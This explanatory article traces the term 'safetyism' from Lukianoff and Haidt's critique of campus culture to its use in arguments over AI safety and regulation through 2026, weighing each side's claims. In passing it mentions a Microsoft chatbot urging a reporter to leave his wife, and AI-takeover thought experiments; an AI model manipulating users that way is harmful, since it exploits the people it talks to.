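# "Safetyism": from Lukianoff and Haidt's critique of campus culture to arguments about AI

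## What Lukianoff and Haidt meant by safetyism, 2015 to 2018

Critics use "safetyism" to describe a culture that treats safety as sacred and will not weigh it against other goods. The lawyer Greg Lukianoff and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt popularized the term in 2018 with *The Coddling of the American Mind*, a book about American universities and child-rearing. Since 2023, some technology writers have used it to criticize AI safety, though people disagree about whether it fits there.

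AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems. The phrase covers both preventing catastrophes that advanced AI might cause, up to human extinction, and the more everyday job of keeping chatbots from producing offensive, false or dangerous text. The precautionary principle, which comes up in the same arguments, is the rule that governments should not wait for proof before restricting a technology that might do grave harm. Lukianoff and Haidt were originally writing about students.

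### The 2015 essay

The book grew out of a magazine essay that began with a lunch between Lukianoff and Haidt. Stevens (2018), in *The Coddling of the American Mind*, a blog post about the book of the same name, dates the lunch to May 2014. Lukianoff headed the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), which defends free speech on campus. He told Haidt he was puzzled that students, who had historically opposed administrators who wanted to censor, were now asking for censorship.

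In their Atlantic essay *The Coddling of the American Mind*, Lukianoff and Haidt (2015) described a movement to rid campuses of words and ideas that might cause discomfort. Their evidence was mostly individual cases. Law students asked Harvard professors not to teach rape law. A university in Indianapolis found a student guilty of racial harassment for reading a book with a Ku Klux Klan rally on its cover, although the book honoured students who had opposed the Klan. At Brandeis, an Asian American student group put up a display of microaggressions, small remarks that people count as a kind of violence even when nobody intended harm. Other Asian American students then called the display itself a microaggression, and the group took it down and apologised.

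In the essay, Lukianoff and Haidt called this "vindictive protectiveness". They meant that the movement tried to shield young adults from upsetting words and "seeks to punish anyone who interferes with that aim, even accidentally". They distinguished it from the political correctness of the 1980s and 1990s, which also sought to restrict hate speech but put much of its effort into widening the literary and historical canon. They thought the newer movement was mostly about emotional well-being.

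Their main argument came from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment for depression and anxiety that had helped Lukianoff. Patients learn the names of a dozen or so common distortions in thinking. When they notice one in their own thinking, they name it, describe the facts, consider other interpretations and pick the one that fits the facts best, and their feelings tend to change as a result. Lukianoff and Haidt claimed that universities were teaching students these distortions instead of how to correct them, and they linked several of the distortions to campus practices.

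| Distortion | Meaning in therapy | Campus practice |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reasoning | Taking a feeling as proof of a fact | Treating "I'm offended" as proof that the speaker did wrong |
| Fortune-telling | Treating a bad outcome as already certain | Demanding trigger warnings, notices that course material may upset |
| Magnification and labelling | Inflating small things; pinning a bad trait on a whole person | Looking for microaggressions and calling the speakers aggressors |
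| Catastrophising | Turning ordinary bad events into nightmares | Suspending a professor over a photo of his daughter in a *Game of Thrones* T-shirt |
| Mental filtering | Dwelling on one negative detail | Campaigns to disinvite speakers, of which FIRE counted at least 240 from 2000 on |

Lukianoff and Haidt discussed trigger warnings in the most detail. They gave the example of a woman who panics in a stuck elevator and develops a phobia. Helping her avoid elevators preserves the fear. A therapist would have her look at one from across the lobby until the fear subsides, then push the call button on another day, then ride up one floor. By the same logic, they argued, a classroom discussion of violence is a good place for a traumatised student to encounter reminders of violence, because actual violence is unlikely to follow.

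Lukianoff and Haidt inferred this from clinical practice and did not test it on students. They cited a survey in which 54% of college students in 2014 reported overwhelming anxiety in the past year, up from 49% five years earlier. That rise could have many explanations, and they said they did not mean to imply simple causation. Their recommendations were also fairly mild. They wanted universities to discourage trigger warnings but leave professors free to use them, and to offer new students some training in cognitive behavioural therapy.

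### Who coined the word

The word "safetyism" does not appear in the 2015 Atlantic essay, though some later pages say it does. The You On AI Encyclopedia's *Safetyism*, for example, applies the term to AI policy and credits Haidt and Lukianoff with coining it in the Atlantic. In the *Acknowledgements* of their 2018 book, Lukianoff and Haidt thank Pamela Paresky, Lukianoff's chief research officer at FIRE, for contributing many of the book's important ideas, "including coining the term". Paresky's *Safetyism Isn’t the Problem*, a New York Times article from the Covid-19 lockdowns, also says the term was first used in the book. The word is easy to form, and someone may well have used it earlier, but its current sense comes from the book.

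The complaint predates Lukianoff and Haidt. According to the Cato Institute, the humorist P. J. O'Rourke popularised the epithet "safety Nazi" from around 1980, and in a 1982 article he criticised seatbelts and safety bumpers. Lukianoff and Haidt take the opposite view of such measures.

### The definition

Lukianoff and Haidt define safetyism in the book's first chapter, *The Untruth of Fragility* (2018), as a "culture or belief system in which safety has become a sacred value". They write that people in such a culture become "unwilling to make trade-offs demanded by other practical and moral concerns", and that safety "trumps everything else, no matter how unlikely or trivial the potential danger".

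Safetyism is an unwillingness to weigh safety against other concerns, so a cautious rule is not necessarily an example of it. A school that bans nuts after weighing the inconvenience against a known allergy has made a trade-off. Haidt describes a school that would not. At an orientation for his three-year-old's preschool in 2009, the teacher announced a ban on nuts, peanuts and anything from a factory that processes nuts. Haidt asked whether any child in the class had a nut allergy, and suggested that if none did, perhaps the school could ban only peanuts. The teacher cut him off and said the rules applied whether or not they affected anyone in the room.

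"Sacred" is a term from Haidt's research on morality. Societies rally around a few revered things and will sacrifice for them, and a person who violates one becomes morally tainted. This helps connect "safetyism", the 2018 word, with "vindictive protectiveness", the 2015 phrase. If safety is sacred, even proposing a trade-off looks like an offence, and punishing the person who proposed it makes sense.

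The chapter's closing summary defines safetyism slightly differently, as an obsession with removing threats "both real and imagined", to the point where people refuse *reasonable* trade-offs. An attitude towards a real danger can therefore still count as safetyism. The added adjective also matters, because two people who agree on the definition can disagree completely about which trade-offs are reasonable.

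Safetyism sits inside a larger scheme of three "Great Untruths", which Paresky, who was also the book's chief researcher, lists in Quillette's *Moral Pollution in Place of Reasoned Critique* (2018):

- Fragility: hardship leaves a person weaker, even one who survives it.
- Emotional reasoning: what a person feels is a reliable guide to what is true.
- Us versus them: people divide into the good and the evil, and the two sides are at war.

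The book carries over the idea of emotional reasoning from the essay. Safetyism rests most directly on the claim about fragility. The book gives six reasons why the new culture seemed to emerge so fast between 2013 and 2015: rising teenage depression and anxiety, overprotection together with social media, the loss of childhood play, political polarisation, new ideas about justice, and the growth of university bureaucracy.

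### Why protection is supposed to backfire

Lukianoff and Haidt argue that overprotection feeds on itself. Adults shield children from every imaginable danger, the children become less able to cope, adults take this as a sign that they need more shielding, and the extra shielding weakens them further. They compare this to peanut allergies, which they say can become more likely when young children are kept away from peanuts.

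According to one survey, the rate of peanut allergy among American children under eight rose from four in a thousand in the mid-1990s to fourteen in a thousand by 2008. Parents and schools responded by keeping peanuts away from children. The LEAP study (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy), published in February 2015, tested this approach. Its researchers enrolled 640 babies aged between four and eleven months, all of them unusually likely to develop a peanut allergy because of severe eczema or a positive test for some other allergy. They told half the parents to follow the standard advice and keep peanuts out of the child's diet, and gave the other half a snack of peanut butter and puffed corn to feed the child at least three times a week. At age five, 17% of the children who had avoided peanuts were allergic, compared with 3% of those who had eaten them.

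This is very good evidence about peanuts, but Lukianoff and Haidt claim somewhat more than it shows. They write that allergies surged "precisely because" adults had started protecting children, while the LEAP researcher they quote says only that the old advice "may have contributed". They also extend the finding from the immune system to the mind by analogy, and no trial has randomly assigned children to sheltered or unsheltered upbringings.

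Lukianoff and Haidt borrow the concept of antifragility from the statistician and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb. Taleb calls a thing antifragile if it needs stress to grow stronger and weakens without it, and his examples include muscles, bones and children. By contrast, a china cup is fragile, while a plastic cup survives a fall but gains nothing from it. Lukianoff and Haidt's charge against safetyism is that it treats young people as fragile. They concede that Nietzsche's line about what doesn't kill me is "not entirely correct if taken literally", since some injuries leave lasting damage. They want children to face challenges "within limits, and in age-appropriate ways", but they do not say where those limits are.

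Lukianoff and Haidt use concept creep to explain how protecting people from harm came to include protecting them from ideas. The Australian psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term in a 2016 article on how psychologists' use of words such as abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice had changed since the 1980s. He found that the concepts had spread "downward" to milder cases and "outward" to new but related kinds of cases. Lukianoff and Haidt's book illustrates this with trauma. Early editions of the American psychiatric manual used the word only for physical damage. The 1980 edition added post-traumatic stress disorder, but only for events such as war, rape or torture that would distress almost anyone. By the early 2000s, some therapists applied the word to anything a person experienced as harmful with lasting effects, so the patient's own feeling determined what counted as trauma.

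Lukianoff and Haidt think the meaning of "safety" broadened in the same way. In the twentieth century the word generally meant physical safety. In 2014, guidelines at Oberlin College urged faculty to use trigger warnings to show students that they cared about their safety. The guidelines also warned that a professor who used the wrong pronoun for a student impaired that student's safety in the classroom. At Brown University, before a debate on whether America has a "rape culture", students set up a safe space with cookies, colouring books and a video of puppies. One student who went there felt "bombarded" by viewpoints that went against closely held beliefs. Safe spaces have a longer history than the book's chronology might suggest. *Making safe spaces safer* (2025), an article in the journal *History of Psychology*, traces one origin to feminist consciousness-raising groups between 1968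 and 1988.

### What the authors exempt

Just before defining safetyism, Lukianoff and Haidt write that safety is good and keeping others safe is virtuous, but that "virtues can become vices when carried to extremes". In the same chapter, they call the drop in physical danger to American children a great triumph of the late twentieth century. Between 1978 and 1985 all fifty states made car seats compulsory for children, parents childproofed their homes, consumer advocates went after dangerous products, and child death rates fell sharply. Lukianoff and Haidt call this "a very good thing", but add that the focus on physical safety may in some other ways have gone too far.

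They repeated the line and the definition in The Saturday Evening Post's *The Safety Police* (2019), where they also qualified their argument further. They said that universities have a moral and legal duty to prevent harassment, that students need an easy way to report it, and that most students "are not fragile".

Some people who adopted the word dropped these exemptions. A columnist in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) complained of critics who regard *any* attention to safety as an overreaction and who mock padded playground equipment and school crossing guards. By the book's account, crossing guards are exempt, just as car seats are.

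### Criticism and replies

Moira Weigel wrote the best-known hostile review, published in the Guardian in September 2018. Weigel argued that because Lukianoff and Haidt did not face discrimination themselves, they treated the crises that moved young people to protest as something in the protesters' heads. On this reading, calling a political demand a cognitive distortion avoids answering it. Weigel also noted that Lukianoff and Haidt wrote little about student debt and insecure academic jobs.

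On their *Reviews* page, Lukianoff and Haidt answer Weigel with a link to Paresky's article in Quillette. Paresky pointed to a footnote in which they had predicted such reviews, saying that most critics would mention their race and gender and hint at racism or sexism. Paresky also made the fair criticism that much of Weigel's case was guilt by association, such as the remark that Taleb has admirers on the far right. The answer to Weigel's main point is weaker. Paresky denied that the book treats demands for social justice as distortions, since it has a whole chapter on justice. But a chapter on justice does not show that Lukianoff and Haidt correctly distinguished grievances from symptoms, which is what Weigel doubted.

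Critics who challenged the evidence were more effective. Wilson (2018), in *The Myth of the Campus Coddle Crisis*, shares Lukianoff and Haidt's dislike of safetyism but denies that campuses changed rapidly after 2013. Lukianoff and Haidt's book cites a 2017 survey in which 58% of students called it important to belong to a campus community where they were not exposed to "intolerant and offensive ideas". Wilson points out that in the same survey 91% called it important to be exposed to other students' ideas, even ones different from their own. At least 49% must therefore have agreed with both statements, so many students evidently did not use "offensive" to mean merely "different from mine". Lukianoff and Haidt's book took the survey to show that a majority had come to want protection from offensive ideas, which is also hard to reconcile with their later statement that most students are not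 afraid of ideas.

Wilson thinks the real censors are administrators, who have power that students lack, and that they use safetyism as an excuse in a small share of cases. Lukianoff and Haidt have a decent reply, since bureaucracy is one of the six causes they give, and in The Saturday Evening Post they describe officials who overreact because they will be blamed for any problem they fail to prevent. How much students' beliefs contribute remains in dispute.

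In *The Campus PC Panic*, a review for the American Association of University Professors, the political scientist Scott Lemieux objected that the book draws very broad conclusions from a handful of stories. Its claim about safe spaces rests on the one incident at Brown. Calls from the left to disinvite speakers did increase, but from a small base. FIRE counted 240 disinvitation campaigns over some fifteen years, or about sixteen a year, in a country with thousands of colleges. Lemieux found the chapters on paranoid parenting largely persuasive and accepted that adolescent depression had really risen, but saw no convincing evidence that the Great Untruths were the cause.

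Later work has not closed that gap. In 2022 Jared Celniker and three co-authors reported that college students with more cognitive distortions were also more likely to hold safetyist beliefs, to think that words can harm and to approve of trigger warnings. Lukianoff and Haidt would predict that pattern, but a correlation cannot show whether the beliefs produce the distortions or anxious students find the beliefs appealing. In an update published by FIRE, Lukianoff and Haidt have since described parents who "accommodate" a child's existing anxiety, for instance by calling out constantly so that the child always knows which room they are in. The parents' protectiveness is then partly a response to the anxiety, even if it later makes the anxiety worse.

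Lemieux also noticed a tension in the book, which suggests that parents limit teenagers' time on social media, a form of protection, while arguing that protection makes the young fragile. The tension has grown since Haidt began campaigning against smartphones in childhood. The advice is consistent with the definition of safetyism, because a parent who weighs a phone's benefits against its harms has made a trade-off. The idea of antifragility helps less, because it implies that children need some stress but doesn't provide a way to predict which stresses will strengthen them and which will only hurt them.

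## How the word reached the AI debate, 2020 to 2026

Lukianoff and Haidt wrote about students, parents and universities. During the Covid-19 pandemic other writers used their word "safetyism" to criticize governments, and in 2023 two technology writers used it to criticize people who worry about AI. Many attacks on AI safety make a similar argument without using the word, including two widely read essays by the investor Marc Andreessen.

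### From students to governments

The pandemic use began early. The title of Paresky's lockdown article, *Safetyism Isn't the Problem*, suggests that readers already knew the charge.

In a 2024 essay quoted on the P2P Foundation's wiki, Micha Narberhaus took the pandemic as proof that large parts of Western societies now value safety above civil liberties. Narberhaus cites *The Coddling of the American Mind* and repeats its argument that children who never play unsupervised do not learn to handle moderate risks or settle their own quarrels, so later they want an authority to step in. Narberhaus adds that Gen Z were the most likely to call for lockdowns and masks, but gives no figures. Even if that is right, young people may have wanted to protect older relatives, who were in far more danger from the virus. Giving up some liberty for safety is also a trade-off, perhaps a bad one, and counts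 as safetyism in the book's sense only if people refused to weigh the two.

A writer at National Review described talking with Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, about safetyism as an ethic that seemed to be spreading through American institutions. The resulting essay leaves out childhood but touches on public-health policy, so it probably dates from the Covid years. The writer argues that where safety is the highest value, people learn that claiming to be unsafe is the best way to get institutions on their side, and that officials learn to fear such claims. Officials therefore minimise risk and avoid making their own decisions, since any decision might hurt someone.

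The National Review post does not mention Lukianoff and Haidt, but it keeps the core of their definition, objecting to "an absolute preference for harm reduction" over liberty, fairness, tradition and hierarchy. The people at fault have changed, though. Lukianoff and Haidt worried mainly that protection makes the young fragile, and timid officials were only part of their explanation. In the American Compass version, the leaders are still timid, but the students are shrewd rather than fragile. A writer can apply that version to any regulator because it does not depend on how anyone was brought up.

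### "Against Safetyism"

The newsletter Pirate Wires published *Against Safetyism* (Hobart and Huber, 2023) on 17 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. Byrne Hobart publishes The Diff, a newsletter on finance and technology, and Tobias Huber is a writer and tech founder.

Mike Solana, who runs Pirate Wires, wrote an introduction more cautious than the title. Solana denied being a "blind accelerationist", called work on AI as dangerous as it is important, and thought concern about it was generally justified. He objected to talk of firebombing data centres and to complaints about racist computers and chatbots breaking up marriages. (A Microsoft chatbot had recently urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife.) He then suggested that safetyism was "perhaps, more dangerous than any of the field's most existential concerns". Taken literally, this makes too much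 caution a greater danger than human extinction. Solana offered no argument for this ranking, leaving that to Hobart and Huber.

Hobart and Huber begin with the reaction to ChatGPT. In this opening, which RealClearBooks ran a day later under the same title, they recall Elon Musk's remark that with AI "we're summoning the demon" and describe two thought experiments. In one, Roko's basilisk, a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. In the other, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips uses up everything else, including people, to make more. They think these scenarios depend on questionable assumptions: that engineers cannot build safety measures into such systems, that nobody can contain them, that natural selection will shape a future AI, and that a superintelligent AI will always turn evil.

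The last of these assumptions gets the paperclip example wrong. The example is meant to show that an AI could destroy people without malice, simply because its goal left them out. The assumptions about safety measures and containment are better targets, but a worried person need not hold them in such a strong form and may think only that the measures might fail.

Hobart and Huber also apply the word to science. They argue that researchers have become less willing to take risks, chiefly because universities and funders judge them by citations. Crowded fields attract the most citations, so exploratory work gets less attention and money. Ethics committees, peer reviewers and commissions slow research further. In their view, all this helps explain why scientific productivity has fallen for decades. They add that university administrations started growing at about the time of "the first safetyism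 conferences" in the 1970s. They may mean the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering.

The match in dates is weak evidence, because a lot else changed in the 1970s. The point about citations is more plausible, but it concerns a different sort of risk. A scientist who picks a crowded field to collect citations is protecting a career, not anyone's physical or emotional safety. Hobart and Huber conflate the fear of failing with the fear of causing harm and stretch "safetyism" to cover both.

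They restated the argument in *Boom: Bubbles and the End of Stagnation* (2024). Their main thesis is that financial bubbles do more good than harm, because the few big technological successes more than pay for the crashes. Both men are partners at a technology investment firm, according to The New Atlantis' *Are We Under-Bubbled?*, so they have a stake in the argument. In a passage on page 13, which the blog Cafe Hayek reprinted as a *Quotation of the Day*, they claim that "AI safetyism" has become dominant in Silicon Valley. They warn that the obsession with alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, could hold the field back and "become an existential risk in itself".

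The argument seems to be that opponents of a technology count the harm it might do and overlook the harm of going without it. Hobart and Huber's examples are nuclear energy and fracking, where they say critics tracked some tons of carbon dioxide and ignored others. By this reasoning, blocking a technology that would have prevented harm is also dangerous. The danger grows with the technology's power, and AI may be the most powerful technology yet.

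Nuclear power is a good example, since the coal plants that ran in place of nuclear ones emitted far more carbon. Their example of space exploration does not fit, because the critics they describe are making a trade-off when they complain that it takes money from more important problems on Earth.

The step from delay to existential risk is also bigger than it looks. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A delay of some years, however harmful, would cause neither unless it became permanent or another catastrophe struck that AI would have averted. The claim about Silicon Valley looks doubtful as well. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes years of feuds and competition among the four biggest AI labs before they endorsed a slower pace in September 2026.

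In a later interview, Blaze Media's *Masters of Boom*, Hobart and Huber make much the same case without using the word "safetyism". Hobart blames ageing electorates, arguing that voters who have already done well prefer policies that reduce risk. Huber points to a loss of religious meaning, and says that the biggest risk for civilisation is not taking enough risks. These explanations have little in common with Lukianoff and Haidt's, in which overprotected children grow into anxious students.

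### Andreessen's essays

The introduction to the same interview names Andreessen among the people who embraced *Boom*. Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs AI companies, and in 2023 he published two long essays defending AI and technology in general. Neither essay contains the word "safetyism" or mentions Lukianoff or Haidt. He may have used the word in a post or an interview, but readers who describe these essays as attacks on safetyism are adding the term themselves.

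In June 2023, Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, which called the fear of AI a moral panic (Andreessen, 2023). Shin (2023) reported in Fortune that he wrote it because, in his words, a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. Andreessen argued that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off such a panic. He conceded that some technologies had done harm and that a panic can start from a legitimate concern, but he argued that the panic inflates the concern until serious problems become harder to deal with.

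Andreessen then turned to motives, using the economists' story of Baptists and bootleggers. During Prohibition, devout reformers sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and smugglers got rich from the ban. His Baptists are people who really believe AI may kill everyone. His bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out their competitors, along with safety researchers, whom he described as "paid to be doomers". He also compared the believers to an apocalyptic cult. He argued briefly against the extinction risk itself, saying that AI is mathematics and code, that it is not alive and so has no goals, and that the people who fear it offer no testable hypothesis.

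Safetyism differs from moral panic. People in a moral panic overestimate a danger and may calm down when they learn the facts, while people who treat safety as sacred would refuse trade-offs even after measuring the danger correctly. Andreessen comes closest to a charge of safetyism when he attacks the precautionary stance. He says the believers reason that because nobody can rule out a catastrophe, even airstrikes on data centres might be worth it to prevent one.

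Andreessen's discussion of harmful chatbot output is closer to the campus disputes. He had watched the fights over "trust and safety", the industry's name for moderating content and preventing abuse on online platforms. He accepted that every platform must restrict some content, such as child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argued that once a framework exists for restricting the worst content, agencies and activists demand that it cover more and more. He expected the same with AI and thought it would matter far more there, since AI was likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world". Lukianoff and Haidt also complained that a growing idea of harm was being used to restrict speech, but they mostly blamed mistaken beliefs about fragility, while Andreessen blamed a small elite that wanted control.

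In the last part of the essay, Andreessen fully concedes one risk, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He wants governments to enforce existing laws and to use AI for defence. His greatest fear is that China will dominate AI. He takes these dangers very seriously and uses them as reasons to develop AI faster.

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (16 October 2023) conceded much less. He described a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and gave twelve names for it, among them "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "sustainability" and "Precautionary Principle". "Safetyism" is not on the list, perhaps because it is a critics' word and the listed names are mostly ones that supporters use for their own work. He singled out the precautionary principle as "deeply immoral". He claimed that its inventors meant it to stop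 civilian nuclear power, and he called doing so perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. Hobart and Huber had also used nuclear power as their example.

He also quotes Nietzsche on the Last Man, a contented creature who works as a pastime but "is careful lest the pastime should hurt one". This passage is probably the closest either essay comes to Lukianoff and Haidt's complaint about people who arrange their lives around avoiding harm.

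The manifesto's strongest claim is that people will die if AI is slowed, because AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. That is a fair point about trade-offs, and one that safetyism would lead people to ignore. But Andreessen also calls such deaths "a form of murder". If every delay is murder, it is hard to see what risk could justify one, and speed becomes something that people may not trade away, as safety does under safetyism.

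In a comment on the Progress Forum, Moritz Wallawitsch cited Andreessen's June essay for the point that AI can also increase safety, and linked to a Works in Progress article on "anti-growth safetyism". A commenter on the Roots of Progress newsletter argued that the "massive benefits from AI are not being properly weighed against risks", which fits the 2018 definition of safetyism rather well. This commenter objected only to the wrong kind of safety measure, such as the rules Europe was then drafting, and feared that regulation would do to AI what it had done to nuclear power.

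Andreessen now sits on PCAST, the council that advises the White House on science and technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, CSIS's page for a podcast interview with him.

### Conservatives in 2025

By the middle of the decade, the word had become a name for a group of people. The newsletter From the New World quotes its author's article about *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios in which AI rapidly surpasses humans. The article, published in the conservative magazine City Journal, says that the history of innovation "offers reason to doubt the safetyists". It argues that research fields follow an S-curve, in which discoveries come in a burst and then taper off as the field matures, as happened with antibiotics, railroads and computer processors.

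This is an argument about how fast AI will improve. It gives no reason to think that the forecasters refuse trade-offs, and "safetyist" here seems to mean little more than a person who expects AI to be dangerous. There was also little sign of progress tapering by September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly that summer (Amodei, 2026).

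*Beyond Safetyism*, an essay published in American Affairs on 20 August 2025, applies the word to AI policy under President Biden and then argues for regulation. Congress had just dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws after social conservatives and defenders of states' rights objected. The essay attributes many conservatives' initial opposition to AI regulation to "Biden-era safetyism".

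On this account, much of Trump's coalition thought that fear and weakness had been the left's great failing during the pandemic. They saw the same failing in Biden's executive order on AI, which they took as an attempt to "swaddle a scary new technology" in so much red tape that it could not hurt anyone. Warnings about existential risk reminded them of climate activists, and efforts to remove bias from algorithms looked to them like an attempt to write progressive politics into software. The author partly shares this view and partly just reports it, and allows that the warnings about extinction may be reasonable. The account is a plausible explanation of conservative attitudes, but it does not name a trade-off that Biden's officials refused to consider, so "safetyism" here means something closer to timidity.

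The author then proposes keeping children away from chatbots unless a parent or teacher consents. Society already sets age limits for powerful things, such as cars and guns, and addictive ones, such as alcohol, and the author thinks chatbots resemble both. Children are more likely to let a chatbot do their thinking, mistake its inventions for facts, or depend on it for friendship. The companies' terms already set age limits, but the author notes that signing up for ChatGPT took about twenty seconds, with no check of age or parental consent.

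Most of the essay's reasoning concerns the rule's downsides. The author separates what a model can do from the friendly, humanlike way it talks, and argues that most of the harm to children comes from the way it talks. An age limit would therefore leave medical research, industrial uses and competition with China almost untouched, and adults could still make their own bad decisions. The author is thus weighing safety against other goods. The essay does not credit Lukianoff and Haidt with the word "safetyism", but while arguing against safetyism it cites Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge on the damage that smartphones do to children, to support more protection.

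### The dispute over slowing AI, autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models. Within nine hours, Berkowitz reported, the four biggest labs had endorsed slower development. Critics seem to have preferred other charges to "safetyism". The conservative Washington Free Beacon's editors wrote in *Hey Dario* (2026) that Amodei "must be the most annoying CEO in the country". A few days before Amodei's announcement, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, had warned on Fox News that AI could take over the world by the end of the decade. The Daily Wire ran a commentary on his appearance as a case of "AI hysteria", much as Andreessen had talked of hysteria in 2023.

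Amodei wrote that people accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture, which here means getting the government to write rules that favour one's own company. A month later the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) made a similar list in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, and neither list includes safetyism. On Alexander's list, some critics said the companies were advertising their products by calling them dangerous, and others said they were distracting people from nearer problems such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular accusation was regulatory capture.

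Safetyism would also have been an awkward charge to bring against Amodei, who wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits and that building it too fast would be reckless. He expected progress to "still seem fast" after a slowdown. Accusing him of bad faith was easier, and Alexander answers that accusation with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This is good evidence that people with no commercial motive share the fear, but it would not clear anyone of safetyism, because sincere people can also refuse trade-offs.

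Matthew Petti came closer to Lukianoff and Haidt's argument in Reason, a libertarian magazine, on 22 September. Petti treats the fear as sincere, even "almost religious", but argues that acting on it would make AI less safe, because a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the technology in the hands of a monopoly. The public, in Petti's view, would understand AI less well and lack the tools to defend itself against people who misuse it. Lukianoff and Haidt had also argued that protection backfires, but their concern was that it weakens the people it protects, while Petti's is about who ends up holding power.

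## Whether the AI usage keeps the original meaning

Lukianoff and Haidt did not limit their definition of safetyism to students, so critics can fairly apply the term to AI. How well it fits depends on which kind of AI safety the critics mean. Rules about what a chatbot may say are fairly close to the campus disputes. Work to prevent a catastrophe is less similar, because it protects different things for different people and does harm in a different way when it goes too far.

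| | Campus safetyism | Chatbot content rules | Preventing AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people protect | Feelings, under the name of safety | Feelings and mental health, sometimes lives | Lives, and humanity's control of its future |
| Whom they protect | Students, who would supposedly grow through exposure | Users, especially vulnerable ones, and possible victims of misuse | Everyone, including people who never use AI |
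| How protection does harm | It makes the protected person fragile | It restricts speech and withholds useful answers | It delays cures and growth, or lets someone worse take the lead |
| Whether they refuse trade-offs | Yes, by definition, though critics dispute how common this is | Depends on the rule | Many weigh the costs openly, but some put extinction beyond any price |

### Chatbots and the widening of "safety"

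The campus critique applies to AI most closely when people call a model's upsetting answer unsafe. Some researchers want safety tests for language models to cover offensive language, and others want the tests to measure effects on users' "emotional wellbeing". Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, cite both proposals as evidence that "safety" has undergone concept creep, the process that Lukianoff and Haidt described in campus culture.

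Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, the engineering discipline behind the rules for power stations and aircraft. Engineers in this field usually call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli compare this definition with statements by governments, research institutes and AI researchers. They quote examples but do not count them, so they show that people use the word in wider senses, but not how many do.

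They find that the word has widened to cover both milder harms and new kinds of harm. It once referred to death, injury and severe psychological damage, and now extends to moods and general wellbeing. It also covers existential risk and systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute urged the British government to adopt an "expansive" definition, and its list of harms ranged from self-driving car crashes to poor labour practices among suppliers. After the AI summit in Britain that year, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the governments' declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

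This partly supports the critics. If fairness, democracy and human rights all count as safety, little is left to weigh safety against, and people may stop noticing the trade-offs they make. Fearnley and Habli report a similar worry about tests that lump safety together with other good properties. But they think a broader meaning of safety could help, because it pushes developers to say which harms they mean and how they weighed them. They do not say whether the change is progress overall.

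Fearnley and Habli's explanation gives the critics less support. Lukianoff and Haidt blamed campus concept creep mostly on changing beliefs, while Fearnley and Habli point mainly to the technology. AI systems adapt to individual users, hold humanlike conversations and reach huge numbers of people, so they can cause harms that older machines could not. Fearnley and Habli accept that people may also have become more sensitive to risk, but they think much of the concern is for users who are less resilient than most. A rule that treats every adult as one of those users would resemble the preschool nut ban Haidt described. An extra safeguard for a suicidal teenager would be different, as would a refusal to explain how to build a biological weapon, which protects other people's lives rather than the user's feelings.

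Counting existential risk as an outward extension of the engineering sense seems odd, because death was always a core concern of safety science and extinction is death on the largest possible scale. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also covers the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value, which go beyond physical harm. Their answer is fair for those losses, but the old engineering definition already covers extinction. That definition also implies a trade-off, because calling some risks unacceptable implies that others are acceptable.

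### Whether the two fears belong together

Andreessen's June 2023 essay gives the reverse history, in which "AI safety" first meant stopping AI from killing everyone, and concern about hate speech and misinformation grew out of it later and partly replaced it. He lists the two as separate risks. He reports that the original group disliked the change and that some of them wanted to rename their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism". But he uses "AI alignment" for the campaign against harmful output. Fearnley and Habli list value alignment among the problems studied by people who fear a catastrophe, which is the more usual meaning. A reader who applied Andreessen's definition to other writing on alignment would mistake work on controlling AI for an attempt to police speech.

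In marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs called the comparison with social media a "bad analogy". He thought the people worried about AI were clearly not the people who want speech codes. His example was Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known proponent of the view that AI will kill everyone, who "ain't exactly woke". Jacobs himself called Yudkowsky "pretty weird" and saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. In a 2023 reply to Andreessen, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also accused him of conflating the two groups. Patel agreed that people overstate the danger of misinformation, but thought Andreessen had failed to engage with the danger of AI that pursues the wrong goals.

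Andreessen could answer that it doesn't matter whether the two groups overlap, because officials could also restrict speech with powers created to prevent a catastrophe. That is a reasonable worry about government, but it doesn't show that the two fears come from the same attitude.

At least one prominent safety advocate does not treat everything called safety as equally urgent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". Yet in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees room for federal law to override state rules on content labelling, deepfakes and child safety, which he treats as "ordinary regulatory questions". He would not allow this for rules on the most advanced models. He is not arguing for less protection of children, since federal rules could also be strict, and his position doesn't show what he thinks of trigger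 warnings.

### Learning from mistakes

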